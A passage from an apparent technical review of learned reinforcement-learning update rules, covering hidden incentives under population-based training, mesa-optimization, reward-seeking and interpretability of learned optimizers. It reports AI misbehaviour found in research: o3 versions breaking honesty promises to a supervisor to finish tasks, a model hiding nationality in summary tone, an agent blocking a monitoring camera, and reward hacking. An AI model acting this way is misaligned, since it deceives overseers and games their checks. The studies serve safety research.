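A learner that always predicts zeros has an expected error of $1 + \sigma^2$ per step. One that keeps $\hat{y}_2$ just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to its current error but removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step, for a total of 1.25. The deliberate mistake lowers the expected error whenever $\sigma^2$ is more than 0.25. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, it cuts the error from 2 to 1.25.

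Gradient descent on the current error doesn't find this. The slope of the error with respect to $\hat{y}_2$ is $2\hat{y}_2$, which pulls the prediction back to 0 wherever it starts, so learners trained this way pass the test.

### Playing against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action:

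| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately than cooperating, but it lowers the reward on the next step by 1. Constant defection therefore earns −1/2 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. The designers want a myopic agent, so they count defecting as correct and cooperating as a failure. Cooperation represents any behavior that gives up immediate reward for a more favorable future.

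The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of cooperating, $p$. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a discount of 0. If the agent cooperated last time with probability $q$, its expected reward now is

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The inner loop treats $q$ as fixed. Reward then falls as $p$ rises, so the inner loop lowers $p$. But if an agent keeps the same policy, $q = p$ and its reward is $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$ at the same rate as it falls when $q$ is fixed.

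### What population-based training does

Krueger and colleagues mainly used population-based training (PBT) as the outer loop. PBT trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it ranks them and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters. It then randomly changes every learner's settings. In these tests, PBT changed the learning rate and ranked learners only by their results on the last of the $T$ steps.

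Policy gradient agents almost never cooperated without an outer loop, but often did with PBT. This cooperation, which counted as failure, became more common when PBT intervened at shorter intervals. It also became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The prediction test showed the same pattern.

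A longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation, because PBT produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step. The formulas above show why. PBT compares agents that each live in their own environment, where the last action probably came from the same policy as the current one. A cooperative agent has usually just cooperated, so it scores well even over a single step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. They trace the first two steps, and the rest of this table follows from the same payoffs:

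| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What PBT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
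| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

Defection spreads while there is earlier cooperation to exploit, but population-based training (PBT) then removes defectors. Each agent's whole policy is one number, so it can't plan or care about the future, and its apparent foresight comes from selection alone.

To test whether the problem was specific to PBT, Krueger and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agents' parameters to increase the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when $T$ was more than 1. With $T = 1$, this outer loop credits each action only with its own reward and, like the inner loop, doesn't account for how the state came about. The average level of cooperation stayed well below 1. Since the slopes are constant, individual agents probably drifted to one extreme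 or the other, so the average would reflect how many went each way, but the published averages can't confirm this. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has published code for replicating parts of the test.

An earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described meta-learning as creating a hidden incentive. The 2020 wording is more exact, because the reward for cooperating is in the payoff table from the start and the outer loop only makes it affect what the agent learns.

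### A failure with no outer loop

Q-learning, an ordinary algorithm, can also fail the same test. It keeps an estimate of how good each action is and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount of 0, it should learn that defecting gives more immediate reward. Yet in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

The agent took a random action on 10% of steps, so an agent that preferred to defect did so about 95% of the time. Its estimate for defecting settled near $0.95 \times (-\tfrac{1}{2}) + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.45$, which matches the measured value. In the failed runs, the estimates for both actions stayed around −0.07. When such an agent tries defecting, it first benefits from its past cooperation, and the estimate for defecting rises. It then defects repeatedly, gets −1/2 each time, and the estimate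 falls until it is below the estimate for cooperating. This happens because the algorithm treats a correlation between the agent's past and present actions as an effect of the present action.

This failure was much more fragile than the one with PBT. It occurred in 10 of 30 runs overall, and only when the researchers started the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of mutual defection; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. When the failure did occur, it was still present after 50,000 steps. A discount of 0 in the code is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent is myopic.

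### The simulated news site

The recommender experiment has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will click, and the site puts that article first. The user's interest in that type of article then grows a little, as repeated exposure to a story tends to make people believe it more. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

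Twenty recommenders learned in separate copies of this site, with the same starting users. Every ten steps, the outer loop only copied the parameters of the most accurate recommenders over those of the least accurate ones. Over 20 trials, this made predictions improve faster, but the audience also changed faster and users' interests moved further from where they started. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

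A recommender might change its users more just because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was higher. Only fairly strong learners seem to exploit the incentive, so testing a weak model could make an unsafe training method look safe.

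The simulation is crude, and its designers built in the influence on users. It can show that an outer loop increases this influence, but not how much influence real recommenders have. The result held only when the audience began with a roughly even mix of users and changed faster than users' interests did.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward now, the benefit therefore goes to the next learner in that copy.

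In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a fraction $q$ of the learners cooperate and swapping gives each learner the state that a typical member of the population left behind. Cooperators then earn $q - 1$ on average and defectors earn $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Defectors earn more at every value of $q$, so PBT copies them. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, and it eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

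Swapping didn't work for the recommender. The copies of the site drifted apart as their users changed, so a network that had adapted to one audience was often wrong for the next. Swapping made learning worse when there was no outer loop and had no clear effect on the shift when there was one. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other. If a company split its users into groups and rotated its recommenders among them, people in different groups would still talk to each other and read the same news.

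### Would a learned rule do the same?

In all these experiments, the outer loop acted directly on the agents' parameters, whereas a learned rule can change an agent only through the updates it produces. Krueger and colleagues point out that PBT has more control than most meta-learning because it selects parameters and intervenes many times in one training run. They didn't test a learned rule, so the rest of this argument is reasoning rather than an experimental finding.

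Suppose a designer wants a myopic agent in the prisoner's dilemma and gives a rule like LPG a discount of 0. The discount is only one of the rule's inputs, and nothing forces the rule to respect it. Because LPG's network reads experience backward, it has already seen the later rewards when it evaluates an action. Let the outer loop control one number, $w$, the weight of the next reward in the signal that reinforces an action:

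$$\hat{\pi}_t = r_t + w\, r_{t+1}$$

Cooperating lowers $r_t$ by 1/2 and raises $r_{t+1}$ by 1, so this signal favors cooperation if $w$ is above 1/2. In a simplified update with step size $\alpha$, the agent's probability of cooperating becomes $p' = p + \alpha(w - \tfrac{1}{2})$, and its average reward is then $(p'-1)/2$. The meta-gradient with respect to $w$ is $\alpha/2$, which is always positive. For an agent with $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average reward is −0.275 when $w = 0$ and −0.225 when $w = 1$. An outer loop that scores return would keep raising $w$ until agents cooperate, even though the discount is still set to 0.

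In one respect this would be worse than what happened with PBT. When PBT stops, a myopic inner loop pulls its agents back toward defecting, whereas a frozen rule with $w = 1$ would train every later agent to cooperate. The discovery environments wouldn't need to contain any users to manipulate. Giving weight to later rewards helps in almost every video game, so a rule could learn to do so there and then do the same when training a recommender whose developers were counting on myopia.

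This matters to people who choose myopia for safety, though it isn't a flaw in LPG or DiscoRL, which are supposed to look ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be later. In one of its toy tasks, an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode. A far-sighted agent instead blocks the camera and pushes in both blocks. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so this trick increases total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The myopic agent didn't learn the trick, which became more likely as the agent optimized over more steps. An outer loop that tuned this number of steps for total reward would therefore tend to choose one large enough for the trick, even without learning a whole update rule.

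Other experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show how easily information about results can enter myopic training. In one, a language model summarized loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. When the researchers scored each summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. A lifetime return would similarly bring information about results into a learned update rule, but through the outer loop.

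Some rules will probably cause less trouble than others. OPEN, the learned optimizer, never receives a reward. It could raise return in the prisoner's dilemma by reversing the gradient, but that would ruin almost any other task, so a search over varied environments should reject it. Such a search would not filter out a rule that looks ahead, because looking ahead is useful in nearly every environment. Limiting the rule to one step of experience at a time would remove the weight $w$, but a lasting memory like DiscoRL's could still let it connect a change in policy with a later rise in average reward.

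A more direct safeguard is to make the meta-objective myopic too. The score has to use states that the agent had no part in producing, which fixes $q$ in the formula above and makes defecting the better choice again. Scoring a single step isn't enough, as the PBT runs with an interval of one step showed. Evolution strategies would pick up the same correlation between an agent's policy and its state, because they compare only overall scores. This safeguard need not bring back short-horizon bias, since the outer loop can wait until the end of a long lifetime before scoring the agent on states it didn't influence. However, the outer loop would still favor rules that make agents steer their surroundings during training if doing so helps them learn.

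Even a myopic system can have an incentive to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement immediately but erodes trust in the site later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click would always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust. An outer loop that scored long-run results could therefore make a myopic recommender treat its users better. To predict whether an outer loop will strengthen or weaken the incentive for a kind of influence they are worried about, developers need to know whether that influence increases reward immediately or later.

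## Whether a learned rule or its agents have goals of their own

In the prisoner's dilemma tests, selection made the agents' behavior look purposeful without giving them a goal. An internal goal would be more worrying because it could keep guiding behavior in situations the selection never covered.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective contained in the system itself. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

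A base optimizer is the process, usually gradient descent on a network's weights, that finds a learned algorithm, and the base objective is the criterion it uses. If that algorithm is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever gave good results in training, not something anyone wrote. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the developers intend, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

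In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things scores as well in these mazes as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the red-seeking agent would skillfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned.

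### Where learned rules fit

Hubinger and colleagues considered learned learning algorithms but left them out of their analysis. They call the process that produces such an algorithm a meta-optimizer, which is one level above the base optimizer, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below. They studied search that appears inside a system because it helps with some other task, whereas a learned rule's only task is to optimize.

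But the outer loop is also a search, and the rule is what it finds, so the same definitions apply at two levels:

| Search process | What it finds | Criterion | The result is a mesa-optimizer if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | the learned rule | meta-objective | compares possible updates or plans by an objective of its own |
| Inner loop | the trained agent | reward, as the rule turns it into updates | compares possible plans by an objective of its own |

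The criterion in the second row is hard to apply to learned rules. PPO's base objective is roughly the expected return, but LPG's updates need not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, because a neural network keeps producing new targets. DiscoRL's targets also depend on its memory. "Inner alignment" can then mean that the agent's goal matches the reward or that it matches what the rule reinforces, and an agent could meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

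### Agents that learn with frozen weights

A learned rule changes another network's weights, but an agent with a memory can also learn while its own weights stay frozen. Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both described this approach in 2016, the first group calling it RL² and the second meta-reinforcement learning. The agent is a recurrent network that receives its last action and reward with each new observation, and its memory carries over between episodes of the same task. A hand-designed rule first trains the network's weights on many related tasks. After that, the agent improves at each new task while only its activations change.

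Suppose a task has two levers, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A payout from lever A multiplies the odds that A is the good one by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a miss divides them by 9. Results from B count the other way. The odds are therefore $9^n$, where $n$ is the number of results that favor A minus the number that favor B, so the agent only has to remember $n$. At $n = 2$, the probability that A is the good lever is 81/82, or about 99%. The best policy is to pull A when $n$ is positive and B when it is negative.

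DeepMind researchers said in 2018 that a second learning algorithm had emerged in agents of this kind. When a summary of their work appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, some readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to avoid. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that the finding was basic theory. An agent that cannot see which lever is better has to use its observations to find out, so any successful training will produce a policy that depends on them. Shah accepted that people could call this a separate learning algorithm, but did not think it should change anyone's mind about the risk.

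Others defended the finding. One pointed out that OpenAI had also described similar agents as learning in their network's activations. Another cited research suggesting that these networks track the quantities an ideal statistical learner would need, rather than just repeating the last rewarded action. In the lever task that quantity is $n$. But a counter and a threshold do not amount to a search, so Shah's objection holds for cases like this one. If an agent improves while its weights are frozen, it is using its memory, but it may not be searching.

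Harder tasks might favor real search. A later forum post sketched how an agent could imagine several likely versions of its task, work out the best action in each, and choose the action that does best across all of them. Its writer expected such planning to emerge as training scales up, but conceded that a network might learn shortcuts that lead to the same choices. A critic replied that the really dangerous planners would probably come from systems whose programmers had built planning in. Neither writer had proof of their prediction. Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, which is a more generous reading than Shah's.

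### Looking for search inside the rule

The smallest learned rules clearly don't meet the definition. LPO's network only limits how far an update changes one action's probability, so it has no alternatives to compare.

The loss network in Evolved Policy Gradients does not search either, but gradient descent searches for agent parameters that reduce the network's output. Together they form an optimizer with a hand-written search and a learned objective. If that objective favors hopping forward and the developers now want the robot to hop backward, they face the red-door problem even though the loss network contains no mesa-optimizer.

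DiscoRL's rule is a more serious candidate because part of its memory lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. If that memory held the current strength of exploration, the direction of its last change and the average reward before that change, the rule could keep changing the strength in one direction while reward rose, and reverse when it fell. For example, if a strength of $k$ gives an average reward of $-(k-3)^2$, a rule starting at 0 and moving in steps of 1 would get average rewards of −9, −4, −1, 0 and −1, then return to 3. This would be a search over ways of training an agent, guided by a score held in memory, and 128 memory units are more than enough for it.

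That example is hypothetical. Disco103's scores don't show whether it does anything similar, because a fixed exploration schedule might produce the same scores. If Disco103 does, its internal objective is most likely average reward, which is close to what its designers asked for.

The clearest example of search inside a learned rule is CG-FPD, a readable program from the experiments by Sygkounas and colleagues that searches over simulated action sequences. The outer loop selected only for return, and the language model introduced planning as a way to get it. CG-FPD is technically a mesa-optimizer, and its objective differs from the base objective because it favors long episodes. But anyone can read that objective in the code, and CG-FPD isn't dangerous because it plans only a few steps ahead in toy environments, where it can't do anything harmful.

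### What a rule would need for an aim of its own

A rule that pursued its own aim across different situations would need enough capacity to represent the aim, a memory that outlasts single updates, and information about the situation it is in. Current rules differ widely in these respects:

| Rule | Capacity | Memory between updates | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | small network | none | ratio and advantage of one action; training progress in the time-aware version |
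| OPEN | small recurrent network | a little for each of the agent's parameters | gradients, dormancy, training progress |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | loss network over up to 1,024 steps | small memory that gradient descent adjusts | states and actions |
| LPG | about 200,000 weights | none | rewards, action probabilities and predictions for 20 steps |
| DiscoRL | 754,778 weights | 128 units for the whole lifetime | similar signals, plus advantages and batch averages |

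None of these rules receives direct information about its developers, the outer loop or the purpose of the agent it trains. DiscoRL could still pick up a sign that it was in use and no longer under selection. No lifetime in discovery was longer than 200 million steps, so if the rule's memory kept track of time, it could register that training had gone on for longer than that. But the outer loop never scored what the rule does past that point, so nothing would have selected for a special response to the sign.

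Selection is the fourth requirement, and no current outer loop seems to provide it. A rule that sacrificed return for some other aim would score lower during discovery, and the search would move away from it. An aim can survive only if it raises return during discovery, as giving weight to later rewards does in nearly every game, or lowers it very little. A fixed tendency that raised return in the discovery environments is therefore a much more likely problem than a rule with plans of its own. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and the same still seems true of the rules in the table.

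### How an update rule shapes an agent's goals

Trained agents are more likely than the learned rule to have goals, because they can be far larger and they observe the environment and act in it.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right through the level. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, the two goals produce the same behavior and the same reward.

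The update rule can determine which goal the agent learns. For example, an agent might choose between left and right using two weights, $w_r$ for going right and $w_c$ for going toward the coin. While the coin is on the right, the agent goes right with probability $\sigma(w_r + w_c)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both weights start at 0, and training continues until they add up to 4, when the agent goes right 98% of the time. The plain policy gradient updates both weights equally, so each ends at 2. A rule that takes steps three times as large for $w_r$ as for $w_c$ ends with $w_r = 3$ and $w_c = 1$.

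When the coin is on the left instead, the probability of going right becomes $\sigma(w_r - w_c)$, which is 50% for the first agent and 88% for the second. The two agents had the same reward function and ended training with the same return, so both rules would get the same score under a meta-objective that evaluated the trained agents in the training environment. A learned optimizer such as OPEN can produce differences like this because it computes a separate update for each parameter.

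The example illustrates a general argument that, in ordinary training, reward is a number the update rule uses to change the network's weights, not something the network receives and tries to increase. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model can take actions that lead to high reward without representing the concept of reward. An agent's goals therefore depend on its starting weights, its experience and the update rule, as well as on the reward. Developers who don't know how a rule turns reward into updates don't fully understand what shapes the agent's goals.

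An experiment with hand-designed updates gives this some support. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used monitors to detect when language models were cheating on a task. They confined the updates from those attempts to a designated set of parameters, rather than penalizing the cheating, and removed those parameters after training. This could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitors had missed, while the models still learned the intended task. The models were small and the monitors simple, but redirecting the updates changed what the models learned.

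This argument can be overstated, because even with PPO's public formula, people cannot tell whether an agent will learn to want coins or to run right. An unknown rule adds uncertainty to a process that people already predict badly. The rule may also matter less than the starting model. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how reinforcement learning can have rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the model's properties before training strongly affect what training reinforces.

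### Which traits training amplifies

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied how training language models spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. They derived the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Its estimates closely tracked the traits measured in models trained with GRPO.

A stripped-down version shows how a trait can hitchhike. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how such training can collapse a model's range of strategies, derives an update of the form

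$$\Delta \pi_i = \eta_0\, \pi_i f_i + \text{noise},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $\eta_0$ is the learning rate. The factor $f_i$ combines the advantages of many answers, weighted by how strongly each is linked to answer $i$. Ignore the noise and the links between answers, so that $f_i$ is just the answer's own advantage $A_i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Advantages average zero, so the share of answers with the trait changes by

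$$\Delta \bar{z} = \eta_0\, \text{Cov}(A, z).$$

If four of eight sampled answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones are boastful, the covariance between boastfulness and advantage is (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. With $\eta_0 = 0.1$, one update raises the share of boastful answers from 50% to 52.5%. The tone becomes more common because it happens to accompany correct answers, even if it does nothing to make them correct.

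A learned rule can change this result without changing the reward. LPG replaces the advantage with its own signal $\hat{\pi}$, so the trait's spread would depend on how the trait varies with that signal. If a rule reinforced the one correct answer without the boastful tone five times as strongly, perhaps because the model had given that answer a low probability, the covariance would be exactly zero and the tone would stop spreading. A different learned signal could make it spread faster.

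### When the trait is seeking reward

Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, a trait with more serious consequences. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents the grader (whatever scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Because the definition concerns how beliefs affect behavior, researchers can test for reward-seeking without settling whether the model searches internally.

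A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave the same when the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain feature and the developers prefer its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If $R$ is how often a copy shows the feature, the measure is

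$$\text{logit}\, R(\text{grader for, developers against}) - \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader against, developers for}),$$

where $\text{logit}\, R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The method passed a check on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, it picked out the right one each time.

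They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could keep a promise to a supervisor to be honest or break it to complete its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

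One caution is that the early version broke promises less often after either set of documents than before, which Højmark and colleagues suspect is because the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The rise in reward-seeking also varied between evaluations and comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports failing to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after this kind of training. The o3 result is strong evidence that training can increase reward-seeking, but the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that it always does.

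*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should become dominant during training. In each environment, a model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. Learning in one environment also carries over to similar ones, so reward-seeking can benefit from training in every environment, while local skills may carry over less well. In the model, if reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as its rivals, it takes over once the training environments are varied enough, and it needs more variety if it is rarer at the start.

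The writer calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including that improving local skills does not help the reward-seeking approach. A commenter pointed out that the writer's model ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking mostly relies on skills the agent needs anyway, it may not be worth learning. The commenter also noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favors whatever generalizes, and reward-seeking is only one possible example.

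Nine months later, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training setups. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

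### Do these findings carry over to learned rules?

These studies concern rules that people wrote, but there is a good argument that the main findings also apply to learned rules. Any rule that works makes high-reward behavior more common, and traits that accompany such behavior tend to spread with it. A learned rule that raises return more effectively might spread them faster. Reward-seeking is also hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward. Neither the update rule nor a reward-based meta-objective in the outer loop favors an honest model that gets the same reward.

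Another reason to expect the problem to carry over is that varied discovery environments select for updates that work in all of them. In the toy model, habits that transfer between environments prevail. If a rule's updates made learning transfer better, they could favor reward-seeking, as more varied training would.

However, the size of every effect depends on the rule. The covariance example shows that a change in the learning signal can stop a trait from spreading. The time-aware version of LPO, which Jackson and colleagues discovered, pushes the probability of some bad actions back up early in training, so a trait could rise and then fall for reasons that a study of GRPO would not reveal. With a reward-free loss, as in Evolved Policy Gradients, the finished rule never receives the reward whose influence these studies measure.

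A DiscoRL agent starts from random weights and plays video games. It has never read about graders, so it has no beliefs about them that synthetic documents could change. It can still learn the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did, but the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured requires a model that already has some idea of how people train and score it.

The GRPO variants that Xia and colleagues found with a language model would be better to study, because they already train language models. Researchers could train copies of one starting model with ordinary GRPO and with the best variant, using the same questions and rewards, and then measure reward-seeking in both. They would need to compare the copies at the same average reward. Otherwise, if one rule learned faster, the effects of its extra progress would look like effects of the rule itself.

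## Reading what a learned rule does

Researchers can study two update rules by comparing the models they train. They can also examine a rule itself, which raises three separate questions: what function the rule computes from an agent's experience, why that function trains agents well, and what agents it produces.

Knowing the function a rule computes is not enough to predict how the agents it trains will behave. Even with PPO, whose formula is short, you can't tell from the formula whether an agent will learn to collect coins or to run right. Agents can also turn out differently when the rule and the game stay the same. Gaspard used the rule from the small replication of DiscoRL to train five agents on Space Invaders, changing only the random seed. Three agents scored between 271 and 284. The other two scored 19 and 34, far below the average of 150 for agents trained with the rule's random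 initialization.

A description of a learned rule can still rule out some behaviors. For example, OPEN never receives the reward, so it cannot respond to it directly. A description can also reveal a defect before anyone trains an agent.

### Learned optimizers as dynamical systems

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) analyzed four learned optimizers for ordinary training, without reinforcement learning. Each was a recurrent network that received only the gradient as input and handled every parameter separately. The tasks were linear regression, minimizing the Rosenbrock function (which has a curved valley), separating two crescents of points, and recognizing handwritten digits. On its own task, each learned optimizer achieved a lower average training loss than three carefully tuned standard optimizers.

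Such an optimizer has an internal state $h$. A new gradient $g$ changes the state, and the state determines how the parameter $x$ moves:

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues held a learned optimizer's state fixed, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting update. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. They could therefore use the slope of the learned optimizer's curve to measure its effective learning rate in any state.

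The curves flattened at large gradients, which is a soft form of gradient clipping, a common technique that stops one huge gradient from causing a huge update. The flattening matters only when gradients are large enough to reach the flat part of the curve. During training, some gradients were that large on the Rosenbrock function, but almost none were in linear regression.

Momentum took more work to find. They searched for fixed points, which are states that do not change while the gradient stays at zero. Close to a fixed point the network behaves almost linearly, so its behavior splits into independent parts of the form

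$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k.$$

This is the textbook formula for momentum, a running total of past gradients that shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ at each step. With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient still has 35% of its original influence ten steps later. In the Rosenbrock optimizer, one such part dominated. Moving the state along the corresponding direction shifted the whole curve up or down, just as accumulated momentum does in a hand-written optimizer. Some learned optimizers had exactly the best hand-tuned value of $\beta$ and performed the same as hand-tuned momentum.

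Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for learning rate schedules by giving the optimizers only zero gradients. In two of the four, the state still drifted along a path on which the slope of the curve changed. The gradients could not have caused this change, so both optimizers had learned a schedule that depends only on time.

The last mechanism they found on all four tasks was learning rate adaptation. They held the gradient at various nonzero values and found the fixed point for each. These points formed an S-shaped line, and the curves of update against gradient were flatter toward its ends. A run of large gradients therefore pushes the state into a region with a lower learning rate. RMSProp, a standard optimizer, achieves a similar effect by dividing each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

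The digit optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers, but the evidence that it was responding to depth is weaker, because gradient sizes differed between layers too. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this result correlational and acknowledge that they lacked a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms work together.

These methods worked partly because the optimizers had a single input, so one curve could show everything an optimizer would do in a given state. LPG's LSTM takes in 120 numbers, six for each of 20 time steps. A curve could show the effect of changing one of them, but only for fixed values of the other 119.

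The search for fixed points might carry over better. DiscoRL's rule has 128 memory units that last for an agent's whole lifetime. An experimenter could feed this memory constant or artificial signals and watch how it changes, which would help test whether the rule searches over ways of training an agent. If the memory followed the same path whatever rewards it received, the rule would have a schedule. If it changed direction whenever average reward fell, that would be some evidence of search.

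### A learned rule small enough to plot

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), a rule that people could analyze because its only learned part was a small neural network. PPO's objective equals $\rho A$, the policy ratio times the advantage, minus a penalty for changing the policy too far. The researchers replaced the penalty with the network and learned its weights with evolution strategies, using as the fitness score the final return of agents that controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

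The network receives $1-\rho$, $\log\rho$, the squares of both, and each of these four numbers multiplied by $A$. All eight inputs are zero when the policy has not changed, and the network has no constant terms, so the penalty is then zero, as a convergence theorem requires. The search began near PPO's own penalty.

The rule depends on only two quantities, so one heat map can show all of it. Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of the objective with respect to $\rho$, which is positive where the rule raises an action's probability and negative where it lowers it. When an action had a negative advantage and its probability had already fallen a long way, LPO raised the probability again, whereas PPO would only stop lowering it. When an action had a positive advantage, LPO kept raising its probability past PPO's limit, but less and less strongly.

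They then wrote a formula with the same two features and named it Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). It has no connection with direct preference optimization, a method for training language models that shares the abbreviation. The penalty is

$$f(\rho, A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\!\left((\rho-1)A - 2\tanh\frac{(\rho-1)A}{2}\right) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \text{ReLU}\!\left(A\log\rho - 0.6\tanh\frac{A\log\rho}{0.6}\right) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

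where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The slope of $\rho A - f$ then gives the push on an action's probability, shown here beside PPO's with $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Advantage | Policy ratio | PPO's push | DPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

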